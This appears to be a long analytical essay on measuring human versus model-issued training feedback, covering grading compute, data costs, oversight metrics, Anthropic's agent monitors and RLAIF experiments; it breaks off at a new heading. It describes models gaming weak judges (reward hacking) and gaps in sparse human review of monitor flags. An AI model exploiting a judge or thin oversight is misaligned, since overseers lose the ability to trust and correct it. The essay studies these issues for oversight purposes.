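Suppose a model in reinforcement learning writes an answer and trains on it. Each token of the answer takes 2 operations per parameter to write and 6 to train on, or 8 in total. A judge of the same size uses 2 more to read each token and, if its reply is a tenth as long as the answer, another 0.2 to write the reply. Grading therefore takes 2.2 of the 10.2 operations, or about 22% of the run's compute. With a judge a tenth of the size, grading takes 0.22 of 8.22, or about 3%, even though a model still issues every reward.

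| Source of the rewards | Grading operations, beside 8 for writing and training | Grading share of compute | Rewards issued by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of the same size | 2.2 | 22% | 100% |
| Judge a tenth of the size | 0.22 | 3% | 100% |
| Same-size judge that writes as much as it reads | 4 | 33% | 100% |
| Same-size judge, majority of 32 votes | 70.4 | 90% | 100% |
| Test suite | Almost none | About 0% | 0% |

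A lab could move its grading share from 3% to 90% without changing which rewards come from people and which come from models. The share depends on how large the judge is, how much it writes and how often it votes, as well as on other details of the run. For example, if a reference copy of the model also reads every answer, the share in the first row falls to 18%.

The hypothetical run in the previous section shows how much a measure based on compute can differ from one based on counting rewards. Models issued 70% of the run's rewards, but the answers checked by a program were much longer than the rest. If the reward model and the judge are each as large as the model being trained, and the judge again writes a tenth as much as it reads, grading takes only about 4% of the compute. Most of the rest is used to generate the long mathematical answers and train on them.

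The denominator also needs stating. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's first reasoning models, it assumed that their additional training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base models. If a same-size judge had used 22% of that additional compute, it would have accounted for between 0.2% and 5% of the total. A developer that wanted its reliance on model judges to look small could choose pretraining plus post-training as the denominator.

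Grading compute is more useful as a check on a reported count. Suppose a lab reports that a judge with 100 billion parameters graded 4 million answers, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 each time. That should take 2 × 100 billion × 1,100 × 4 million operations, or about 8.8 × 10^20. If the cluster's records show a hundred times as much compute for that judge, either it graded far more answers than the lab reported or it used much more compute on each. An auditor could ask the lab which it was without reading any of the training data.

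The comparison requires access to the lab's internal records. Those 4 million verdicts would cost about $5,000, assuming a high-end chip rents for $2 per hour and runs at 10% of its peak speed. That amount is too small for an outsider to find in a company's accounts.

### What outsiders can estimate

The totals that outsiders can see are far larger. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies submit before selling shares to the public, on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the $8.945 billion covered the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025. The article doesn't break out human data, synthetic data or grading. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts compute spending in the third quarter alone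 at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The 4 million verdicts would cost about one two-millionth of that quarter's total.

Even a filing that listed data costs would help only if it separated spending on licensed text, labelling, and other human work for training. Payments to a contractor who compares answers and to one who writes programming exercises could both appear as "data".

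Estimates of how labs divide their compute rely on more guesswork. For 2024, Epoch AI started from press accounts of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled that cost to $2 billion, bringing R&D compute to about $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

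Epoch then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it used evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days, and that each chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3. The low values together give a total of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the ninefold range still makes the estimate very uncertain.

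Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai. They took R&D compute spending from the two companies' listing documents and estimated the cost of each released model from the number of operations in its training:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

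Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. A run of 10^25 operations, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, would cost about $22 million at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu considered plausible for pretraining, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

Final training runs took an estimated 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The remaining 77–90% paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data. Compute for judging could fall in either part. A judge that scores answers during the final run is part of that run's cost, but one that labels comparisons months earlier probably belongs with data generation in the larger part. The estimates therefore show where a large amount of model-generated feedback might be paid for,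 but not how much there is.

For other labs, even the total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's total is easier to estimate because it disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

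These methods are good at tracking how fast a lab is growing, but they cannot measure how much it relies on model-generated feedback. That depends on how the lab divides its compute among tasks, which better estimates of the totals would not reveal and only the lab can disclose.

### What a fixed budget buys

But outsiders can study the prices labs face. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what a developer gets for the same money spent on human preference data or on synthetic data. Earlier comparisons had mostly matched the number of examples, which hides the main advantage of synthetic data, its lower price per example.

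The team at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained the open models Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, either to give helpful answers in conversation or to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers and then trained it directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. They spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on data of each kind, and added a $13,000 budget for human data alone to see whether it would eventually catch up.

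The human comparisons came from existing public datasets. To estimate their cost, the researchers took a 2022 Anthropic project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and divided that amount by the number of examples, which gave $1.30 to $1.55 each. They used $1.30. This figure covers only labour and estimates what it would cost to commission a similar dataset, not what the existing ones actually cost.

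For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played a user with a randomly chosen persona, wrote the conversation, and produced two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair 32 times with the answers in random order, and the majority decided the label. At commercial prices per token, an example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. Of the $1,068 that the helpfulness dataset cost, about $16 was for writing the conversations and $1,053 was for judging them. A ledger with one line for "synthetic data" would not show that 98.5% of this spending was for feedback.

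The researchers measured success by win rate, how often a third model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, but Olmo's fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000 as the model stopped mid-sentence more often. The same budgets bought only 76 to 769 human examples, and models trained on the best human source, HelpSteer3, stayed close to their starting win rates. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

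Human data did worse on summarization. Budgets up to $1,000 barely changed Olmo's or Llama's win rates, and at $13,000 human data still trailed synthetic data for all three models. Llama's best win rates were 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% untrained to 20% with 230 human examples, and recovered only after about 6,000.

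Human sources also differed greatly from one another. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes scored lower on helpfulness than they had before that training, even though the researchers had filtered the data. Votes depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. A lab's accounts would not distinguish spending on such data from spending on careful annotation.

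The researchers split a $13,000 budget between the two kinds of data in several ways, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. No mixture had an average win rate clearly above that of the better single source, and the mixtures often did worse than both. With Llama on summarization, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%. These results seem to conflict with the Skywork results in the previous section, where a small human set greatly improved machine labelling. But Skywork used its human labels to find and correct the models' mistakes, whereas Banerjee and colleagues pooled the two datasets. They list targeted use of human data as a question for later work.

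For measurement, the price gap behind these mixtures matters more than the win rates. At roughly 130 to 1, the number of synthetic examples for each human one is:

synthetic examples per human example = (synthetic spending / human spending) × 130

If a developer spends 90% of its budget on human data, it gets (10 / 90) × 130, or about 14.4, synthetic examples for each human one. A $13,000 budget would buy 9,000 human examples and 130,000 synthetic ones, so models would supply 94% of the labels for 10% of the money. Even if the developer spent 99% on human data, it would get about 1.3 synthetic examples per human one. People would supply half the labels only if more than 99.2% of the budget went to human data.

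The ratio also changes with the price of human work. If human examples cost $100 each, as expert work may, the same 90:10 split buys about 1,100 synthetic examples for every human one. Inferring the mix of labels from the mix of spending therefore requires accurate prices, which labs negotiate in private.

The win rates may not apply to frontier labs. The models were small, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic conversations, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, not the whole network. A stronger generator or judge might raise the point at which synthetic data stops helping, or change the cost of reaching it. The pattern held when the human price varied between $1.00 and $1.60, but Lambert's figure for some preferences is more than $10.

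A model also judged the final results, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, its judgments matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, its judgments matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. This is reasonable support for a noisy measure, though the check covered only 100 comparisons, labelled by members of the team. A simple bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because the models trained on synthetic data produced shorter answers on average.

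### Why spending on people can rise while they judge less

Available revenue figures suggest that labs are paying people more for data, even though synthetic preference data are so cheap. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI's revenue was about $870 million in 2024 and that the company expected $2 billion in 2025. They estimate that the combined 2024 revenue of Scale AI, Mercor and other labelling companies was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold in a year while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, but they attribute much of the labelling growth to Mercor's exceptional rise and don't expect it to continue at that rate.

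The comparison counts labelling companies' revenue from all customers, but only the compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu's work suggests that if every lab had resembled OpenAI, where final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending, labelling would have cost about 30% as much as R&D compute. That would still be a large expense, but smaller than compute. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving market. Anthropic alone now spends more on compute in a quarter than Scale AI hoped to earn in all of 2025.

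In two case studies, Zhu and Kang compare the cost of compute with the cost of human-made training data. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute and roughly 140,000 tasks for its reinforcement learning. At a guessed price of $100 per task, human-made tasks would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotated examples, which they value at $60,000. Even if these prices were ten times too high, the human work would still cost more than the compute in both cases. But MiniMax had not published its labelling costs, and the calculation applies only if people made every example.

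Most of this work would not count as feedback. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a person writes a problem and its solution once, and a program marks every attempt. If a model made 16 attempts at each of 140,000 problems and went through the set ten times, the program would issue 22.4 million rewards. The lab could have paid human authors $14 million, yet no person would have judged any of the outputs. Nor does a person judge the outputs when an expert writes a rubric and a model applies it.

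A lab can therefore greatly increase its spending on people while the share of judgements they make falls sharply. In the following invented example, a human judgement costs $5 and a model judgement costs 1 cent. In the second year, the lab also starts paying experts to write tasks and rubrics.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 2 million | 4 million |
| Model judgements | 2 million | 96 million |
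| Spending on human judgements | $10 million | $20 million |
| Spending on expert tasks and rubrics | None | $10 million |
| Spending on model judgements | $20,000 | $960,000 |
| People's share of judgements | 50% | 4% |
| People's share of spending | 99.8% | 97% |

The lab has tripled its spending on people and doubled the number of human judgements, but models now make 24 judgements for every one that a person makes. The lab could still honestly announce that it was investing more than ever in human feedback. If wages rose, it would spend even more on people for the same number of human judgements.

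The fall to 4% also doesn't prove that people have lost influence. The experts paid $10 million in the second year may have set the standard for most of those 96 million judgements. To show whether they did, a lab would have to split its spending on human data between judging outputs and writing the tasks, tests and rubrics that programs and models apply.

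## The case for tracking what people still decide

A lab's accounts could show how much it paid experts to write rubrics, but not whether anyone read the rubrics that models wrote, checked the resulting grades, or had the power to change a reward that was going wrong. Two labs could have the same budget and the same machine share of 95% and still differ in all these ways. At one, a person approves every rubric before use, and staff re-grade a random sample of the judge's verdicts every day. At the other, models write, apply and revise the rubrics, and staff look only at the finished model's benchmark scores. Most worries about model-generated feedback concern labs like the second, so a useful measure should distinguish the two.

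Human decisions are also few enough that a lab can log each one with a name and a date. One approved rubric can govern 100,000 rewards, so a run in which models issue 14 million rewards might involve only a few hundred human choices about what to reward. Tracking these decisions also avoids counting every increase in automation as a loss of control. If a model judge scores twice as many answers under the same rubrics, the machine share can rise, but the share of rubrics that people approved stays the same.

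### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues call the quantity they ultimately care about the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

The need for oversight grows with the number of decisions, the error rate of AI systems, and the damage an error could do. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools available, while oversight achieved is the understanding and control that people actually have. A company can leave capacity unused to save money and time, or through negligence.

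A lab's models might draft 1,000 rubrics a month, of which staff read 500. A year later, the models might draft 10,000 and staff read 1,000. The lab could truthfully announce that people review twice as much as before, but if every rubric needs one careful reading, the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved has grown from 500 rubrics to 9,000. If the drafts have instead become so reliable that reading a sample of 1,200 is enough, the gap has shrunk to 200.

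Chan and colleagues give further reasons why automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But AI-made results may be harder for people to understand, and their errors harder to notice.

Nobody can calculate the difference for a real lab, because understanding and control have no common unit. Companies and regulators would also disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, and recommend reading several metrics together. For example, it would be a bad sign if AI played a larger part in important decisions while defects in AI-made work became more common.

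### Four measures for feedback

Apart from the two on compute and capital share, four of their metrics are especially useful for tracking what people decide, and each has a counterpart for training feedback.

| Metric for AI research | Measure for feedback | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Approval share | Rubrics that a person read and approved before use | All rubrics used in the run |
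| Researcher time allocation | Re-grade rate | Model grades that a person graded again | All model grades in the run |
| Defects found after review | Overturn rate | Re-grades in which the person rejected the model's grade | All re-grades |
| What AI may do without approval | Protected share of reward changes | Kinds of reward change that need a person's approval | All kinds of reward change possible during the run |

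Chan and colleagues propose a short survey when a company approves a high-stakes decision, such as a training run or a deployment. It would ask whether AI generated the options, drafted the memo, flagged a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted with few changes. It would also ask how people oversaw the AI. The answers would be highly sensitive, and staff might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. Choosing a rubric is a similar decision on a smaller scale, because it determines what thousands of rewards will favour. An approval form could record who drafted the rubric and what the approver changed.

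The approval share needs a second version that weights each rubric by the number of rewards it governs. If people approve 900 of 1,000 rubrics, the unweighted share is 90%. But if the other 100 are general-purpose rubrics that govern 60% of the rewards, the weighted share is only 40%. In some pipelines, a model writes a new rubric for every prompt, and a person may approve the instructions for writing 200,000 of them. That is a real decision, but the lab should count it as one approval of one document, because otherwise the approval share could reach 100% without anyone reading a rubric.

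Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories, such as debugging code or reviewing AI output. Staff privacy is one obstacle, and the software cannot measure how hard anyone is thinking. The re-grade rate measures finished work instead, and a lab could combine it with the hours spent re-grading. If staff re-graded 2,000 answers in 20 hours, they spent an average of 36 seconds on each, which may be enough time to check a greeting but not a mathematical proof.

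Re-grade rates will look tiny. If a judge scores 4 million answers and people re-grade 2,000 of them, the rate is 0.05%. But the precision of an estimate from a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size, not on the fraction of answers it covers. If people overturn 120 of the 2,000 grades, the overturn rate is 6%, and the usual margin of error puts the rate for all 4 million between about 5% and 7%, or 200,000 to 280,000 grades that a person would have rejected.

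Random samples are much worse at finding rare faults. A flaw that affects one grade in 10,000 would distort about 400 of the 4 million rewards, yet a sample of 2,000 would have an 82% chance of including none of them. A lab should therefore also re-grade suspicious cases, but report those results separately, because people will presumably overturn more of those grades.

The overturn rate is based on what Chan and colleagues call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take a random sample of AI-made outputs, such as code changes and data analyses, and record whether a person reviewed each one and how much AI helped with the review. It would then record any defects, how serious they were, and when they were found. Chan and colleagues expect this to take the most effort of the oversight metrics. One difficulty is that reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect.

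People disagree about grades as well. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two researchers who compared the same summaries agreed only 60% of the time. On a task like that, a 40% overturn rate might mean the judge does as well as a second person would. A lab can find out by having two people re-grade part of the sample without either seeing the model's grade first. For grades on a scale, the lab also has to state how large a difference counts as overturning.

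The timing of a correction also matters. In reinforcement learning, a reward usually changes the model's weights soon after the judge issues it, so overturning the grade the next day doesn't undo what the model learned from it. The correction affects training only if the lab fixes the rubric or goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Labels for preference training can sit in a file for weeks before use, which gives people time to correct them. A lab should therefore report how many of the overturned grades people caught before training used them.

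Chan and colleagues propose tracking permissions with a list of the actions that AI systems may take, such as starting a training run or modifying production code, and the level of human approval each requires. They consider this moderately to highly feasible, because any company that uses AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) must already decide what the agents may do. A version for feedback would list who may edit a rubric, change the weight of a criterion, rewrite the judge's instructions, replace the judge or switch off a test during a run. If an AI agent may do two of these five things without approval, the protected share is 60%. The list is more informative than the percentage, because replacing the judge can change every grade, while editing one rubric changes only a few.

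### What Anthropic measured

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's R&D is done by AI rather than people, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

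The first measurement, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted a much more detailed equivalent for AI research. It listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The results for Anthropic in August 2026 come from Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary for Korean developers.

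| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1 | People, with occasional help such as lookups | |
| 2 | People, with AI speeding up parts of the task | |
| 3 | AI does large parts under close human direction | More than 64% |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
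| 5 | AI, with little or no human involvement | 0% |

The level 3 figure follows from two others that Anthropic reported, 26% at level 4 and more than 90% at level 3 or above. The share at level 4 had been below 1% in February 2026.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July 2026. It organized them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

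People still approve the result of level 4 work, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads". Within six months, the share of the company's AI research that people mainly supervise and approve in this way rose from under 1% to 26%. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk in moving from collaboration to AI leadership as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The index tracks that movement, but it doesn't measure how carefully people supervise.

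The second measurement comes closer to doing so. Automated monitors covered all agent activity in August, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's busiest internal platform. One monitor screens actions before agents take them. According to IT之家, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, which comes to at least 21,000 actions. Another checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. People examine the 50 or so with the highest priority.

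People therefore review about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Because these are the most urgent cases and not a random sample, reviewing them shows little about the other 99,950. To find out whether the software ranks cases well, people would have to read a random sample of the cases it ranked lower and report how often they disagreed, as an overturn rate for monitoring.

The compute figures cover a single week, July 13 to 20. Safety research used 6% of all AI R&D compute and 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentages do not show the company's whole effort on safety. Anthropic reported compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs.

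None of these figures measures training feedback. The index rates research tasks that researchers have handed over, which leaves out a judge that scores 4 million answers during a run, because that scoring is a step of the training process. The monitors check what agents do on the company's systems but don't check whether a reward was right. The compute split separates safety research from other work, without showing how much of training goes to grading.

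The index could still help track the work around feedback. Epoch AI's list includes watching reinforcement learning runs and correcting problems, and a lab could add tasks such as writing rubrics and choosing judges. If Anthropic published the levels for those tasks alone, outsiders would learn whether people still write the standards or mainly approve what models draft. They would still need the re-grade and overturn rates to know what happened after a judge began applying those standards.

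### Rushed approvals, model raters and unwritten exceptions

Chan and colleagues warn that human approval could be perfunctory, and AI companies already produce more than their staff can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human code review has become the bottleneck there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Someone who has to approve 400 rubrics in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so an approval share of 100% would be very weak evidence of careful review.

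A lab can test its approvers by adding deliberately flawed rubrics to their queue, such as one that rewards length for its own sake. If approvers catch 60% of the planted flaws and reject 3% of ordinary rubrics, then probably about 5% of ordinary rubrics are flawed, and 2% are flawed but still get approved. This estimate assumes that approvers never reject a sound rubric and that planted flaws are as hard to spot as natural ones. If planted flaws are easier to spot, the true share of flawed rubrics that get approved is higher.

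Having reviewers re-grade answers without seeing the model's verdict solves much of the problem, because they can't simply approve it. Careless reviewers will then disagree with the model more often, and the lab can detect them by including answers whose correct grades it already knows. The remaining risk is that reviewers will ask a model for the grade, as some of OpenAI's contractors did with their labelling, in which case the overturn rate would measure how often two models disagree.

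Anthropic's index has a related weakness, since Claude rated how much of the work Claude had led. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as close direction, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". If the rater wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, the true share at level 4 would be about 19%, not 26%. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, because it would probably have inflated the earlier figure too.

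Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe the same difficulty in an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR had to work out what a large group of agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. Its small team relied on AI to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and ended up doubting whether the AI had described the agents' behaviour accurately.

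One reply is that a lab can check a model's ratings against other evidence. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session by purpose and compared the results with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model classed as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. That is good evidence for labels that can be checked against records, but no comparable record shows whether Claude led a task. To check that label, people would have to rate a random sample of tasks themselves. Park says outside verification of the index would need, among other things, a common method and checks on the judge by a third party or another company's model.

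Outsiders may also reach a different conclusion from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The four measures for feedback depend much less on a model's interpretation, because ordinary software can log an approval, a re-grade or a change to a reward. They depend on it mainly when AI helps the reviewer, so the log should record what help the reviewer had.

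A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a different objection to tracking the fraction of work that AIs do, arguing that having AIs changes what work a company does. If agents make small experiments so cheap that a lab runs thousands more, the share of work led by AI rises even if people keep all their previous tasks. The re-grade rate has the same weakness. When a lab uses a cheap judge to score answers it would never have paid anyone to read, the rate falls even though people re-grade as many answers as before. The lab should therefore publish the number of re-grades alongside the rate.

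The protected share of reward changes has its own problem, because it describes the rules and staff may not follow them. Chan and colleagues note that a company might grant exceptions easily. A lab can check by comparing the rules with a log of what happened:

approved changes in practice = reward changes a person approved beforehand / all reward changes during the run

If the rules require approval for every change, but people approved only 31 of 40 beforehand, the protected share is 100% and the share approved in practice is 78%. Some of the other nine changes may be harmless. For example, an engineer might disable a broken test at night and get approval the next morning.

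The lab may fail to log other changes because nobody thinks of them as reward changes. If it updates the judge model, for example, every grade can shift even though the rubrics stay the same. The lab should log the update as a reward change and test the new version on answers that people have already graded before using it to assign rewards.

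## The objection that the share measures the wrong thing

Sceptics think the machine share measures the wrong thing, because an outsider can know who issued a judgement and still know little about how good it was or how much human thought went into it. A lab that can log what people approve, re-grade and overturn may not need the share at all.

### How a low share can hide a lack of human judgement

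Suppose a lab trains a model only on programming tasks with automatic tests. The machine share is 0%, since the training uses no reward model or model judge. But an engineer may have written the tests in an afternoon, and perhaps nobody has read any of the millions of answers that passed. If the lab then adds a model judge to catch answers that pass by cheating, and staff re-grade some of its verdicts every week, the machine share rises even though people now oversee the training more closely.

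Replacing human labellers with a model judge raises the machine share, but it may also bring training closer to what the developer intended. A contractor on the 300th comparison of the day may skim, and may not want the same things from an assistant as the developer does. A model judge applies the same instructions to every answer.

AI help can improve people's judgements too. Skywork's labels improved its reward model far more when annotators could use search engines and language models. A lab that wanted to report a low share could ban these tools and accept worse labels.

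Human labels are also noisy. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) gives disagreement among annotators as one reason developers have replaced them with models. Labellers' accuracy can be roughly estimated from how often they agree. If two people make mistakes independently and each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The two researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed on 60% of summaries, so p would be about 72%. A model that picked the better summary 80% of the time would then label more accurately than either of them.

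### What an independent judge adds

The case for keeping the share rests on who catches mistakes. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its answers, and a judge with unrelated weaknesses misses a fifth of them. Then 2% of all answers contain a mistake that training fails to penalise. If the judge shares the misconceptions behind half of the mistakes, and so misses all of those, the figure triples:

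0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06

Adding a second judge with the same misconceptions would not help, and their agreement would look like confirmation. People have misconceptions too, and models learn many of them from human text, but people at least have a chance of noticing mistakes peculiar to one family of models.

Models may also favour answers that resemble their own, in which case training would reward a model for sounding like its judge. If models write the examples, issue the rewards and run the final evaluation, there is no independent check on their judgments.

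If only the quality of feedback matters, replacing people with equally accurate models should not change the results. If independence matters too, the results should depend on how closely the judge is related to the model being trained, even among equally accurate judges.

### Experiments that replaced human feedback

The most direct test of the first prediction is now three years old. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model family at the time, to summarize Reddit posts, to give helpful answers, and to give harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human preferences and another on a much larger PaLM 2 model's preferences between the same pairs of answers, so the machine share of the comparisons went from 0% to 100%. People then compared the results with a baseline, the model before reinforcement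 learning.

| Human evaluation | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Both kinds of training made answers longer, and evaluators may prefer longer answers regardless of quality, but both still beat the baseline after a correction for length. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

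This result favours the sceptics, because completely changing the labeller left average quality, as people judged it, the same on two tasks and improved it on the third. In one test, the judge that scored the helpful answers was the same saved copy of the model that training had started from, yet people still preferred the trained model's answers to the baseline's 66% of the time. But average ratings could easily miss a rare fault or a hidden preference that had passed from the judge to the model.

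Sharma and colleagues then investigated where the gains from AI feedback come from. A popular recipe at the time first trained a model to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences supplied by the stronger GPT-4. For most of the models they tried, the second step raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test instructions, by more than 10 percentage points. But when GPT-4 also wrote the answers to imitate, imitation alone matched or beat the original two-step recipe, and adding GPT-4's feedback gained little or nothing.

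Models supplied all the feedback in both versions, so the machine share was 100% whether the feedback helped a lot or hardly at all. The benefit depended on how much better the critic was than the teacher, and also on which model was trained. Mistral 7B won 68.5% of the time even when it trained on comparisons between Llama 7B's answers, while Llama 7B won only 45.0% with the same comparisons.

The experiment was less informative about independence, because the same model served as critic and evaluator. Sharma and colleagues chose this arrangement to give AI feedback its best chance, but it means the win rates show how often GPT-4 (or Claude, in a second set of tests) preferred the models' answers. They also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare good answers than to write them, whereas comparing two answers can take a model more computation than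 writing one.

Both studies used models that are several generations old, but later work has not overturned their findings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, still says AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. It says the main questions are how closely the AI's preferences match people's and how any bias affects later training. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic preferences beat human ones on summarization, though another model was the evaluator.

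### When the judge is no better than the model

Training with a model judge can also miss most of the available improvement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A copy of each model served as its judge. A much stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans) stood in for a human expert with little time.

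Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised the expert's rating by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of this gain training with cheaper judges could recover. With the copy as judge and the expert used only to decide when to stop, training recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. Within a few hundred steps, the models had learned to raise the judge's scores in ways that lowered the expert's rating.

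| Judge | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model | 8% | 39% |
| Copy given a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Copy fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned judges received new expert assessments every few hundred steps, as the model's answers changed. For stories, they recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer assessments than training directly on the expert's scores, and the full gain with 3 times fewer. For plans, they recovered the full gain with 10 times fewer. The expert's written reasons were important, because when Ye and Benton trained a judge on the scores alone, the story-writing model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.

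A copy of the model gave every reward in all three rows, so the direct share would be 100% whether training recovered 8% of the gain or all of it. The traced share does better on the fine-tuned judge. If the expert were a person, that judge's scores would be traced to the person, and the share would fall from 100% to 0%. But it would stay at 100% for the judge with the rubric, even though that judge graded stories much better than the plain copy.

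These results show that the judge's quality and fresh expert checking matter, but they give no reason to think the amount of model feedback matters by itself. They can't separate the effect of quality from that of independence, because the expert was both stronger than the judge and a different model. The expert was also an AI, and a model may learn another model's judgements more easily than a person's. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

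### Do judges favour their own kind?

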